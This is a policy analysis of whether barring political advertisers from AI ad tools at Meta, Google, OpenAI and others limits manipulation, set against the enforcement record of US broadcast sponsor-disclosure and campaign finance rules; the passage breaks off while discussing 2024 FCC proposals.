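# Can restricting AI tool access by customer category limit political manipulation?

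## Which AI tools are closed to political advertisers, and why

Generative AI tools produce text, images, audio or video from a written request, and advertisers use them to make online content. Several companies that own these tools bar political advertisers from using them or forbid particular kinds of campaign work. Political manipulation here means trying to change political views or votes by deception, hidden sponsorship or concealed automation. Examples include a company secretly funding a "citizens' group" to attack a candidate, or an operator running hundreds of automated accounts that pose as her neighbours. Open persuasion is not manipulation in this sense, so the term does not cover a candidate who argues for a tax cut in an ad that carries her name, even if AI wrote every word and the ad wins votes.

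Whether access limits can reduce manipulation depends first on what the limits are, and they vary widely between companies.

### Meta's bar of November 2023

The best-known restriction came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and the second-largest seller of digital advertising. In early November 2023, it added a note to its help pages barring advertisers from using the generative AI features of Ads Manager, its ad-buying software, for campaigns classed as ads about social issues, elections or politics. According to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE, the note also barred their use in ads for housing, employment, credit, health, pharmaceuticals and financial services.

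The features were modest. Given a short text prompt, they made a new background for a picture, adjusted the picture, or wrote variations of the ad copy. Meta gave them to a small group of advertisers that spring and announced in October that everyone would have them within about a year. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Meta scrambles to stop political advertisers* that a Meta vice president had praised the tools as a gain for "all advertisers" a month before the company excluded some of them.

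Meta said the exclusion would help it "better understand potential risks and build the right safeguards" for sensitive topics in regulated industries. It presented the bar as temporary, saying that these advertisers "aren't currently permitted" to use the tools. Politics was one of several categories on the 2023 list. Others included housing, employment and credit, which have special rules that Meta created as part of a settlement over discriminatory advertising, as its developer guide *Special Ad Categories* explains. The list therefore looks like general caution about ads that carry legal risk. Still, lawmakers had warned that such tools could speed up election misinformation, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's top policy executive, had said a month earlier that the company needed new rules for AI in political advertising.

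The ban covered only Meta's own tools. Marketing Brew's *Meta restricts some AI use in political ads ahead of 2024 election* reported that, in the same week, Meta announced that political advertisers could keep using other companies' AI tools. They had to disclose this use if an ad contained a realistic depiction of a real person saying or doing something that never happened, a realistic depiction of invented people or events, or realistic altered footage. Changes "inconsequential or immaterial" to the ad's claim needed no disclosure. Meta's rules therefore allowed substitution, a blocked customer's switch to another tool, seller or channel, from the start.

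### Whether the bar still stands

In May 2024, Meta still barred political advertisers from its AI creative tools. Marketing Dive reported that Hegeman, a Meta executive, said advertisers on politics and social issues would not get the tools at first. EMARKETER's *Meta is expanding access to AI-generated creative tools*, which covered a wider release of the features, also reported that the restriction would stay.

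Meta neither repeats nor withdraws the ban in its 2026 documents. Its statement on the US midterm elections (Meta, 2026), published in February and updated in June, covers identity checks, payment notices, the freeze on new political ads before election day and the disclosure of AI content, but does not mention its own AI tools. *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated on 16 June 2026, explains how to turn on text generation, image expansion and generated backgrounds, and mentions no excluded class of advertiser. Meta's guide to special categories details the restrictions on housing, employment and finance advertisers, all of which concern choosing an audience, and lists no loss of AI features for any advertiser.

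The ban's absence from the instructions is only weak evidence that Meta has lifted it. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, a February 2026 guide to its automatic ad improvements, notes that the software simply drops any requested feature for which an ad is ineligible. The guide's example is technical (an overlay meant for still images, requested for a video), but a ban on political campaigns could work the same way without appearing in the instructions.

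A change in the disclosure rule is equally ambiguous. Political advertisers once had to disclose any realistic image, video or audio that was "digitally created or altered". The current version of Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* limits the duty to material made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools". The new wording implies that political advertisers use other companies' AI. It may omit Meta's own tools because political advertisers still cannot use them, or because disclosure would be redundant, since Meta explains on a help page that it labels images its own generative features have made or significantly edited. Meta barred political advertisers from its generative tools in 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether it still does in late 2026.

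The uncertainty matters in practice because Meta's tools now change ads without a request from the advertiser. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) draws on reporting by the trade magazine Adweek about agencies that found translated copy, extra links and generated images they had not ordered in running campaigns. Under commercial terms in force since 30 October 2026, the advertiser alone is responsible for whatever the AI features create or change, including features that Meta turns on itself. In 2023, barring political advertisers meant refusing them tools they wanted, but it would now also mean keeping automatic edits out of their ads. If the bar has lapsed, a campaign could find AI changes in an ad that its staff wrote themselves.

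### How an ad enters the political category

Meta applied its ban through its existing procedure for political ads. Every advertiser who sets up a campaign through Meta's programming interface must declare its category: housing, employment, financial products, politics and social issues, or none of these. An advertiser cannot mix political and other ads in one campaign. Human reviewers and machine-learning systems check for wrong declarations, and Meta warns that it may pause the ads until the advertiser corrects the category.

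A political declaration has three further consequences that are common across the industry. The first is advertiser verification, a check on an advertiser's identity before it may buy ads. Meta calls this "authorization" and requires it country by country. The second is a disclaimer on the ad naming who paid for it. The third is inclusion in the ad library, a public, searchable archive of ads the platform has run. For each political ad, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, Meta's library also gives a range for the money spent, some facts about who saw the ad, and the organisation responsible, and Meta keeps the entry for seven years. By 2026 the library held more than 18 million US political entries.

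The category is broad, covering ads by or about candidates, parties and elections, as well as issue ads, which are paid messages about a public question that do not ask for a vote for or against a candidate. Since October 2025, Meta has refused nearly all such ads on its services in the European Union in response to the EU political advertising regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, so the question of which AI tools these advertisers can use hardly arises there.

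### Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Google introduced similar image tools for advertisers in the same weeks of 2023 but restricted them differently. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would block a list of "political keywords" as prompts. Because this filter depends on what someone types, a campaign worker could presumably generate a farmhouse at sunrise, while a museum might be unable to generate a picture of a past president. Google also began to require a disclosure on election ads that contained realistic synthetic people or events. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) does not mention the keyword list in its overview of what Google has published on this year's elections. In that material, Google points to its policies against deception and manipulated media in search and advertising but does not describe the guardrails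 on its image and video generators, so the current status of the keyword block is unclear, as is that of Meta's bar.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the most explicit rule. It prohibits every user from making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and since October 2026 its published wording has expressly included images and video. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also lists what campaigns may do with OpenAI's products: internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administrative work. A party can therefore be an ordinary paying customer. OpenAI explains the rule by saying that the public, campaigns and companies are still working out norms for AI in politics. Bernard supposes that the rule stems from a fear of messages tailored to small groups of voters, and notes that OpenAI's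 formal usage policy was stricter on paper, banning any use for political campaigning.

OpenAI also refuses to sell political ads on its own service during this election cycle. The company links this refusal to its limits on what people make with a model, but it is a separate restriction on who may buy space beside a chatbot's answers.

According to Bernard, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibits a similar range of election uses. It uses classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests, and a team that investigates misuse. Its models don't produce images, video or audio, so its rules mostly cover text and agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Policies vary widely among smaller firms. The search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, ElevenLabs and Mistral have their own election policies, and xAI has no clear ones, so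 a campaign that one firm turns away can go to another.

### Rules about the customer, the use and the content

These measures fall into three kinds. A customer-category restriction denies a tool to a class of buyers, such as political advertisers, regardless of what they want to make with it. A use restriction bars everyone from using the tool for a given purpose, such as mass campaign messaging. A content rule limits what the finished message can contain, for example by banning deceptive depictions of a candidate.

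News reports described Meta's bar as a rule about who the advertiser is, and in effect it came close to that. But its wording applied to "campaigns that qualify as" ads in the listed categories, so Meta classifies the campaign rather than the customer. Suppose a hospital charity sells calendars in November and opposes a ward closure in February. Under the 2023 wording, the same staff could use the same account to generate backgrounds for the calendar ads but not for the protest ads. The buyer's identity is decisive only where Meta's definition depends on who made an ad, as it does for candidates and parties, whose ads qualify whatever they are about.

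OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging restricts a use, whoever the customer is. A volunteer with a free account who generates ten thousand letters for a candidate breaks it, but the candidate's own office may use the tools to draft briefings. Google's keyword block is harder to classify because it applies to everyone who uses the ad tool and relies on words in a prompt as a sign of political purpose.

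Few rules depend only on who the customer is, and the clearest one in these documents grants access rather than denying it. OpenAI offers special access to its models for cyber defence to makers of voting systems registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. That works because a public body keeps a list showing which firms qualify. Nobody keeps such a list of everyone who might pay for a message about crime, schools or the economy, all of which Meta treats as social issues. A company that wants to exclude political buyers as a class therefore has to look at what they are making, so its customer rule becomes partly a rule about use or content.

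### From the model to the voter

A political message made with AI passes through five stages before reaching the public, and the rules described above apply at different stages.

| Link | What happens there | Rules that act there |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | A trained system generates text, pictures or sound | Election rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, for all users |
| Tool | A person reaches the model through a product such as a chatbot or Ads Manager | Meta's 2023 bar, by campaign category; Google's 2023 keyword block, by prompt |
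| Finished ad | The advertiser has a text, image or video ready to run | Meta's and Google's duties to disclose realistic synthetic content |
| Platform | A company sells the space and shows the ad | Verification, disclaimers, the ad library, final-week freezes, refusal of political ads |
| Voter | A person sees the ad | No restriction; the disclaimer and any AI label inform the viewer |

Meta could bar political advertisers from its AI tools because it runs both the tools and the ad platform. It could decide who got its software using a declaration it already collected as a seller of ad space. A company that supplies only the model has no such declaration. It sees prompts and account details, but usually not where the result appears.

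Meta's bar does not stop a campaign from making its video with another firm's tool. Such a campaign first deals with Meta when it submits the finished ad, and it must then meet the disclosure, disclaimer and identity-check requirements. Since June 2026 Meta has also run automated detection for media made with outside tools. When the system finds such media, it adds an AI label, a notice that AI was used to make or alter the ad. Viewers reach the label through a three-dot menu.

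The strongest platform restrictions apply whether or not an ad was made with AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*, reported that Meta would accept no new ads on politics or social issues in the United States from 27 October to 3 November 2026, and would let advertisers change only budgets, bids and end dates on ads already running. Meta's stated reason is that there is too little time to contest new claims in the last days of a campaign, which applies equally to claims written by people and by AI.

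## What must be true for a customer restriction to work

A rule that denies an AI tool to political advertisers reduces manipulation only if three conditions hold. The seller must be able to recognise these advertisers. They must have no close substitute for the tool. And they must include the people who do the manipulating.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. A company could identify and refuse every registered campaign, only for them to open accounts with a competitor the same afternoon. Access controls work best where there is a bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* gives the example of enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons require. Even there, enforcement took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. No comparable bottleneck limits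 the supply of image generators.

### A formula with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the conditions combine. Both the formula and the numbers are an illustration and come from no study.

reduction in manipulation = s × r × (1 − k)

Here, s is the share of all political manipulation that covered customers produce with the restricted tool, r is the share of those customers the seller recognises, and k is the share of blocked work that moves elsewhere.

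Suppose a campaign would circulate 1,000 manipulative messages without the restriction. If covered customers make 400 of them with the restricted tool (s = 0.4) and the seller blocks half of those (r = 0.5), 200 messages are blocked. If the blocked customers make 80% of those 200 with another tool (k = 0.8), 160 still appear and the campaign's total falls by 40, or 4%. If they make only 20% with another tool (k = 0.2), 40 still appear and the total falls by 160, or 16%.

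| Case | s | r | k | Cut in manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Seller recognises everyone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Few blocked customers move | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Category misses most manipulators | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1% |
| Category misses most, all else perfect | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 10% |

When most blocked work moves elsewhere, reducing k, the share that moves, helps most. Lowering k from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles the cut in manipulation, as much as the seller would gain by recognising all of the customers it targets instead of half. Once k is low, better recognition helps more. Neither improvement can remove more manipulation than s, the share that the covered customers were making with that tool.

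The formula is likely to overstate how much restrictions limit deception if r is measured on ordinary political ads, as it is in most audits. People who intend to deceive have more reason to hide than ordinary campaigns do, so a seller will probably recognise a smaller share of them.

### What the restriction costs

The formula also leaves out everyone the restriction blocks for no benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advertisers make 100,000 ads with a tool in a month. Of these, 2,000 are political, and 100 of those are manipulative. The seller's review system catches half the political ads and wrongly flags 1% of the non-political ads.

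The seller then blocks 50 manipulative ads, but 40 of them reappear elsewhere if k is 0.8. To stop the other ten, it also blocks 950 honest political ads and 980 ads that are not political. The 980 are false positives, and there are so many because the 1% error rate applies to a very large pool of ordinary ads.

A high k reduces these harms too, since a blocked museum or an honest candidate can also switch to another tool and lose only some time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limits on the spread of AI in general hinder beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

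### Operators who never declare themselves

Customers who are hiding a sponsor will not declare themselves political. Customers who do are therefore mostly willing to be identified, and the manipulators among them deceive under their own names, as when a campaign fakes a video of its opponent.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation whose accounts the company had banned. The operators controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, the simplest kind of customer-category restriction, but the operators got around it with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An Iranian group in the same report posed as journalists and placed nearly 100 articles.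 Neither group had any reason to present itself to OpenAI as a political customer. Two months earlier, Paganini (2026) had reported in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* on another Russian campaign, built around a fake index of national "sovereignty".

Cases like these lower s because the operators fall outside the category and do much of their work without the restricted tool. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian accounts seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge leaked documents, but much of the centre's published material was apparently original research by its unwitting staff (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI also found that false stories placed in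 established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. A ban on political advertisers does not cover stories that newspapers publish without payment.

If an operator buys ads without declaring them, the failure belongs partly in r, because Meta's 2023 wording covered such ads and reviewers might have caught some. OpenAI's cases come from one company's investigations, so they cannot show what share of all manipulation is covert. They do show that covert operators exist in the kind of manipulation that worries governments most, and that s is close to zero there.

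### Whether blocked work moves elsewhere

The fullest case for the pessimistic view of k comes from research on campaign money. In *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), Issacharoff and Karlan argued that political money, "like water, has to go somewhere". People spend on politics because they care about the result and think spending helps, and a legal limit changes neither. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed caps on gifts to candidates but not on campaign spending, so candidates' demand for money stayed unlimited while the supply shrank. Issacharoff and Karlan predicted that tighter rules on candidates would push money to the parties, and that tighter rules on parties would push it on to independent groups running issue ads.

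They also thought the move would do damage, because a candidate, unlike a single-issue group, has to take positions on many questions and appeal to a broad electorate. On this view, money can do more harm after it moves, so a restriction could leave politics worse than before. That would be a k above 1 in the formula.

Their evidence was weaker than their reasoning, because examples from one state and one race cannot rule out other causes. They cited Wisconsin, where independent spending rose sharply after contribution limits took effect in 1994, and Senator Russell Feingold, who kept to voluntary limits in 1998 until his national party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran their own ads.

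A better test came soon afterwards, in 2002, when Congress banned soft money, the unlimited gifts that parties took from companies, unions and rich individuals. Parties had been spending nearly $500 million of it per election cycle. Political groups organised under Section 527 of the tax code were the obvious new outlet, and the financier George Soros alone gave them more than $23 million. Yet *Change and Continuity in the Financing of Federal Elections* (Magleby, 2006) found that most companies that had been large soft-money donors largely stayed out of these groups. The groups' spending in 2004 fell short of earlier soft money and issue advertising. Some donors were relieved by the ban, because they had been giving only under pressure from party leaders. *Like Water for Conflict* (Rosendahl, 2004) estimated that corporate giving fell by up to 90%.

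Some spending did shift to channels the same law didn't cover. It stopped unions from paying for certain broadcast ads in the last 60 days before a general election, and unions with money left over sent mail instead.

Two later comparisons of US states also count against a k near 1. The Supreme Court struck down bans on independent spending by companies in 2010. Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, compared states that had had such bans with states that never had. Independent spending rose in both groups, but more than twice as much where a ban had been struck down, so the bans had been limiting some spending. Some of the new money may have come from other channels, which the comparison does not settle. The increase was strongest among outlays of about $1,000 to $40,000, and the largest spenders hardly changed. Hunt, Kettler and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Group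 Incentives, Independent Spending, and Campaign Finance Law*, studied state elections from 2006 to 2018 and found no consistent link between contribution limits and independent spending. Close competition between the parties explained the spending better.

So the strong hydraulic claim looks wrong for money, but it may still be nearly right for AI tools. The donors who stopped giving had lost something with no good replacement, because a 527 group could not offer a company the goodwill of a party leader. A campaign that loses one image generator, however, can get much the same picture from another in minutes, and Meta's rules openly allowed campaigns to do this. Covert operators already work this way. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign, apparently run by a marketing company, that came back after an earlier exposure and also made videos with other companies'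 tools. Measurements are needed to show how much ordinary campaigns switch, and the platforms' own bans on political ads offer the nearest test.

### What a leaky restriction can still do

A porous barrier can still be useful. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, argues that the Great Firewall works through inconvenience, since anyone with a VPN can get past it but most people do not bother. She estimates that Twitter has 1 to 2% of the market share it would have in China without the block, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China*. China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall* reports that her research found only about 5% of internet users had ever got round the firewall.

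People who get around China's Great Firewall are mostly young, educated and interested in politics. Sudden blocks work less well. When the Chinese government blocked Instagram in 2014, VPN downloads jumped, and people who had been looking for pictures of pop stars moved on to banned political sites, according to Stanford's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*.

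Friction of this kind would lower k for a volunteer making her first ad, but it would do little to stop a consultant who is paid to find another tool. A customer restriction also creates much less friction, since the user can go to a rival's website and doesn't need a VPN. The argument would gain support if small campaigns shut out of one tool made fewer AI ads overall, and more support if the missing ads were deceptive.

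A seller may also refuse customers to avoid taking part in manipulation itself. A printer who turns away a forged leaflet has not failed if the shop next door prints it. For this purpose, k doesn't matter, and the test is whether manipulative ads are still made with the seller's own tool. Researchers could check a sample of deceptive political ads for the label that Meta puts on images made with its own tools. But a seller can refuse to help with manipulation without excluding a whole category of customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. That refusal depended on the request rather than the customer's category.

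A pause can also buy time, which was Meta's stated aim in 2023. Helen Toner makes the general argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, with hacking and biological weapons in mind. Any given AI ability soon becomes cheap and widespread, so limits on access cannot hold for long, but a short delay gives others a chance to prepare. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether the company builds safeguards during it and applies them when it lets political advertisers in. Meta's newer detection system is hard to credit to the pause, because it looks for media made with outside tools, which the pause never restricted.

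Finally, weak measures can add up. If three independent layers each stop 20% of manipulative ads, together they stop nearly half, because about 51% get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly calls AI only one part of a larger ecosystem and says that the company shares its findings to strengthen defences elsewhere. The arithmetic depends on the layers missing different ads. If one set of false company papers gets an operator past the AI firm's sign-up, the platform's identity check and the disclaimer rule, three layers stop no more than one would. An auditor could check for this overlap by running the same set of covert ads past each layer and seeing which ones get through all of them.

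## The enforcement record of broadcast disclaimer rules

The disclaimer is the oldest of these layers in the United States, where radio stations have had to name paying sponsors since 1927. American broadcasting therefore has nearly a century of evidence on rules that depend on who pays for a political message, what it says or when it runs. For years, federal law also barred companies and unions from buying certain ads that named candidates, which is close to a customer-category restriction.

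### A duty to name the sponsor

The Radio Act of 1927 required a station to announce on air when someone else had paid for a broadcast. Congress carried the duty over into section 317 of the Communications Act of 1934, which also created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce it. The duty is light for ordinary commercials. *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (Henderson, 2025), a judgment of the federal appeals court in Washington, explains that an advertiser meets it by mentioning its company or product, provided the mention makes the sponsor clear.

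*Identifying TV Political and Issue Ad Sponsors in the Digital Age* (Scherer, 2020), a report for Congress, describes complaints in the early 1940s about political organisations that gave radio stations free programmes and passed themselves off on air as "citizens committees". In 1944 the FCC ordered stations to identify whoever supplied material on politics or on a "controversial issue", even if the supplier paid nothing for the airtime. It did not define a controversial issue, and thirty years later it again declined to give detailed criteria and left the decision to stations' good-faith judgment.

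The 1944 rule covered issue ads as well as candidate ads, but it required only the sponsor's name on air. A front group that paid for its own airtime could comply by announcing its name without disclosing who had financed it.

### Express words, and how groups left them out

Campaign finance law also requires candidates, parties and political committees to report what they raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and until 2010 it barred companies and unions from using their general funds to campaign for federal candidates. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court narrowed the rules on independent speakers to messages that expressly called for a candidate's election or defeat, because it feared that the law's vague wording would deter people from discussing public questions. A footnote gave examples, including "vote for", "elect" and "defeat". Lawyers came to call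 these the magic words, and some lower courts treated the list as the test for whether a message was covered.

Groups could then escape the law by leaving out a few words they did not need. *Buying Time* (Krasno and Seltz, 2000) dates the great expansion of this practice to 1996, when companies and unions began to sponsor ads in congressional races. New groups also appeared with names like "Citizens for Reform", often financed by one or two large, secret donors. In Montana that year, a Citizens for Reform ad attacked a candidate for Congress over his private life and asked viewers to call and tell him to support family values. Because the ad never mentioned voting, it counted as an issue ad.

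The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University that favoured tighter rules, measured how often political ads used words of express advocacy. Students at Arizona State University coded about 2,100 commercials from the 1998 congressional races, which had aired more than 300,000 times. According to the Brennan Center's *First Full-Scale Study of Political TV Ads* (2000), only 4% of the candidates' own ads used such words. For the 2000 elections, *Buying Time* (Holman and McLoughlin, 2002) put the figure at 10%, and another Brennan Center paper put it at 9%. Party ads used the words 2% of the time, and electioneering ads by outside groups used them 4% of the time.

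The figures for candidates are the most persuasive. A candidate's own ad is campaigning by definition, so these figures do not depend on a student's guess about an ad's purpose. A test based on the magic words would have missed at least nine out of ten of these ads.

Holman and McLoughlin also estimated that parties and groups spent $30 million on disguised campaign ads in 1998 and more than $200 million in 2000. Some of that rise must reflect the 2000 presidential race, since 1998 had none. A sponsor that avoided the words could use company or union money, ignore contribution limits and keep its donors secret. Even a foreign agent could lawfully pay for such an ad. The older rule requiring ads to name their sponsors was also working poorly. The Brennan Center reported that a quarter of all the ads in 1998 failed to identify their sponsors clearly and legibly.

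### The reform of 2002

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 replaced the list of words with a test based largely on when an ad ran. It defined an "electioneering communication" as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that identified a federal candidate, reached that candidate's voters, and ran within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Companies and unions could not pay for these ads out of their general funds. Anyone else who spent more than $10,000 a year on them had to report it to the FEC.

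To avoid this line, advertisers had to give up something they wanted. An attack ad works just as well without the words "vote against", but it loses most of its value if it cannot name its target or has to run in August. The 60-day test would have wrongly caught only two genuine issue ads out of the 2,100 commercials from 1998. Holman and McLoughlin found that in 2000, genuine issue ads would have made up less than 1% of the ads the test caught.

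Those error rates are probably too favourable. They come from ads made before the rule existed, when nobody had a reason to adjust to it. They also depend on the denominator, which the two sides' expert witnesses disputed when the law reached court. Two mistakes are a negligible share of 2,100 commercials but a larger share of the small number of genuine issue ads. A platform that reports its errors as a share of all the ads it has reviewed has the same problem.

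The 2002 act also introduced the "I approve this message" statement in campaign ads, and enforces it partly through ad prices. Stations must offer candidates their lowest rate for comparable airtime in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. To get that rate, a federal candidate must certify that any ad referring to an opponent will include the statement. On television, it must stay on screen with the candidate's picture for at least four seconds, and on radio the candidate must speak it. A seller that offers a discount has a simple way to enforce a rule, because it can withhold the discount from customers who don't comply. But the approval requirement applies only to candidates, who already identify themselves in their ads.

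### The courts and the undisclosed donors

The Supreme Court upheld most of the act in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) and gave examples of what a sponsor's name could hide. "Citizens for Better Medicare" was a platform for drug manufacturers, and "Republicans for Clean Air" consisted of two brothers who had spent $25 million on ads for their favoured presidential candidate. Both names correctly identified the group that had bought the airtime.

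Four years later, the Court narrowed the calendar test after it produced a false positive. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, wanted to run radio and television ads in 2004 urging listeners to ask their two senators to stop blocking votes on judges. One of the senators, Russell Feingold, a sponsor of the 2002 act, was up for re-election, so the ads fell inside the window. In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), the Court ruled that the ban on company money could reach only express advocacy or its "functional equivalent", meaning an ad that no reasonable person could read as anything but an appeal to vote for or against someone. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that in doubtful cases "the tie goes to the speaker, not the censor". The FEC soon adopted a matching exemption, according to the Brennan Center's *Writing Reform* (2008). Applying the rule then required a judgment about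 each ad as well as a check of the date.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) then removed a restriction on a class of buyers by ending the ban on independent spending by companies and, in effect, by unions. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclaimer and reporting rules, leaving those rules intact on paper. The Court applied them even to ads that merely mentioned a candidate near an election.

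Much of the new money came through organisations that did not have to name their donors. Non-profit "social welfare" groups and trade associations can buy ads under their own names without publishing a list of supporters. In 2007 the FEC had also decided that companies and unions running electioneering communications, including incorporated non-profits, had to name only donors who gave for the purpose of furthering such ads, so donors who gave without instructions were not reported.

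Common Dreams (2016) published the findings of another Brennan Center study, which compared state elections before and after *Citizens United*. Donors were fully traceable for an average of 76% of outside spending in 2006 but only 29% in 2014, and spending from undisclosed sources was on average 38 times higher in 2014. The study covered only six states. SHOOTonline reported that only 12 states kept usable records covering a realistic range of election ads, and nine of those had held statewide elections in all three study years. The researchers had time for only the first six in alphabetical order. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the rise the ruling caused.

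James Bopp, a conservative lawyer, objected that people who make general gifts to a group do not decide whether it buys political ads, so attributing the ads to them would be unfair. This objection is reasonable for long-standing members of a large association but much weaker for a new group with two donors.

Spencer and Wood's comparison of states showed that the bans on company spending held some money back while they lasted. But spending limits restrict honest and deceptive ads alike, and none of these studies counted deceptive ads.

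### Who checks the name

The accuracy of a disclaimer depends on what the station is required to find out. In 1960 Congress required stations to use "reasonable diligence" to learn who was paying, by asking their employees and the people they deal with directly. It also required everyone in the chain of production to report hidden payments to the next party. Violators faced a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

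Public files supplement the on-air notice. Since 1975 the FCC has required stations to keep lists of the executives or directors of groups that pay for messages on controversial issues. The 2002 act added a duty, upheld in *McConnell*, to keep records for two years of requests to buy time for any "political matter of national importance", including the price and schedule. These files are the forerunners of the platforms' ad libraries. Stations have to do little checking, however. Scherer notes that in 2019 the FCC addressed incomplete lists, such as one naming a single officer. A station meets its obligation by asking the buyer or the buyer's agent once whether there are any others.

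The FCC tried to raise that standard in 2021, after reports of foreign propaganda on American stations. In one case, an arm of the Chinese government had used a subsidiary to lease almost all the airtime of a Washington-area station. The rule applied to leased blocks of time and had five steps. One step required the station to look up the lessee in the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets.

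The broadcasters' trade association sued, and in *NAB v. FCC* (2022) the appeals court in Washington struck down the search requirement. The court reasoned that Congress had told stations to ask their employees and sponsors, which created "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", and that the FCC could not add other sources. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation called the decision an "inflexible adherence to statutory text" that neglected the history of the provision. Although the case concerned leased time, the court was interpreting the diligence clause that governs sponsor identification generally.

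Under the FCC's 2024 replacement rule, stations can either complete a one-page certification and ask the lessee to complete one too, or ask the lessee to look itself up in the federal databases and send a screenshot. The rule covers issue ads but exempts candidates' ads. The court upheld it in August 2025. Henderson wrote that stations "must ask the right questions, not require the right answers", and that a station is not responsible if the lessee lies or fails to reply. Even the search that the court struck down would have missed a front company whose name was in neither source.

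### What the FCC has punished

The FCC penalizes broadcasters for hiding sponsors. In 2020 Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of US television stations, paid $48 million to settle all pending investigations. One concerned paid segments about a Utah cancer institute that were styled as news reports, and another concerned whether the company had been candid about a failed merger. Radio Ink describes a $115,000 penalty for a Las Vegas station that broadcast car dealers' commercials as news. It also reports that much of the FCC's work on sponsor identification targets payola, secret payments for playing music.

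Political cases appear less often. In October 2007 the FCC proposed fines over programmes in which the commentator Armstrong Williams promoted a federal education law. The programmes carried no notice that the Department of Education had paid him. Davis Wright Tremaine (2007), a law firm, pointed out that the same rule required stations to file the sponsor's name and address and the names of its directors, and that the FCC had not discussed that duty.

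These cases show that a regulator can make hiding a sponsor expensive for the station when the payment leaves a trace, but not how many hidden sponsors the regulator missed. The penalties are also for leaving out a sponsor's name, so they don't help when a front group gives its own name instead of its funder's.

### A commission without a quorum

The FEC oversees campaign finance rules but has been unable to enforce them for most of the past two years. Its six seats are split between the parties, and it needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty. According to IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms*, party-line deadlocks were already becoming more common before enforcement stopped.

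The FEC lost its quorum at the start of May 2025, after resignations and President Trump's dismissal of a Democratic commissioner. The Congressional Research Service explains that without four members the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a court that it could not authorise its own lawyers to defend a lawsuit.

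The FEC had no quorum throughout the midterm campaign. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted more than 300 pending enforcement matters, roughly a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. On 7 December 2026 the commission still had only two members, both Democrats, and the Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees. If they were confirmed, as looked likely, the FEC would have four members, two from each party, and all four would have to agree to any penalty.

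Given this enforcement record, nobody can infer much about the disclosure rules from the low number of penalties, including whether the rules are badly written. A sponsor who broke them in 2026 also had little reason to expect a civil penalty soon.

### Two responses to AI in 2024

Both agencies considered AI before the 2024 election. In July of that year, the FCC proposed an AI label for political ads on radio and television. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a station would have to tell each political advertiser about the disclosure duty at the time of sale, ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content, and air a disclosure if it did. The proposal relied on the same duty to ask that the court had described in 2022, so an advertiser could hide a fake by answering no.

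Most of the opposition was about jurisdiction and fairness. The FEC's chairman insisted that only his agency could regulate campaign disclaimers. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) called the plan an eleventh-hour change that echoed an initiative of the Democratic National Committee. S&P Global (2024) reported that broadcasters and film studios were concerned that advertisers would switch to other media. The FCC can regulate broadcast, cable and satellite but not online platforms, so a labeling requirement might move AI-made ads online.

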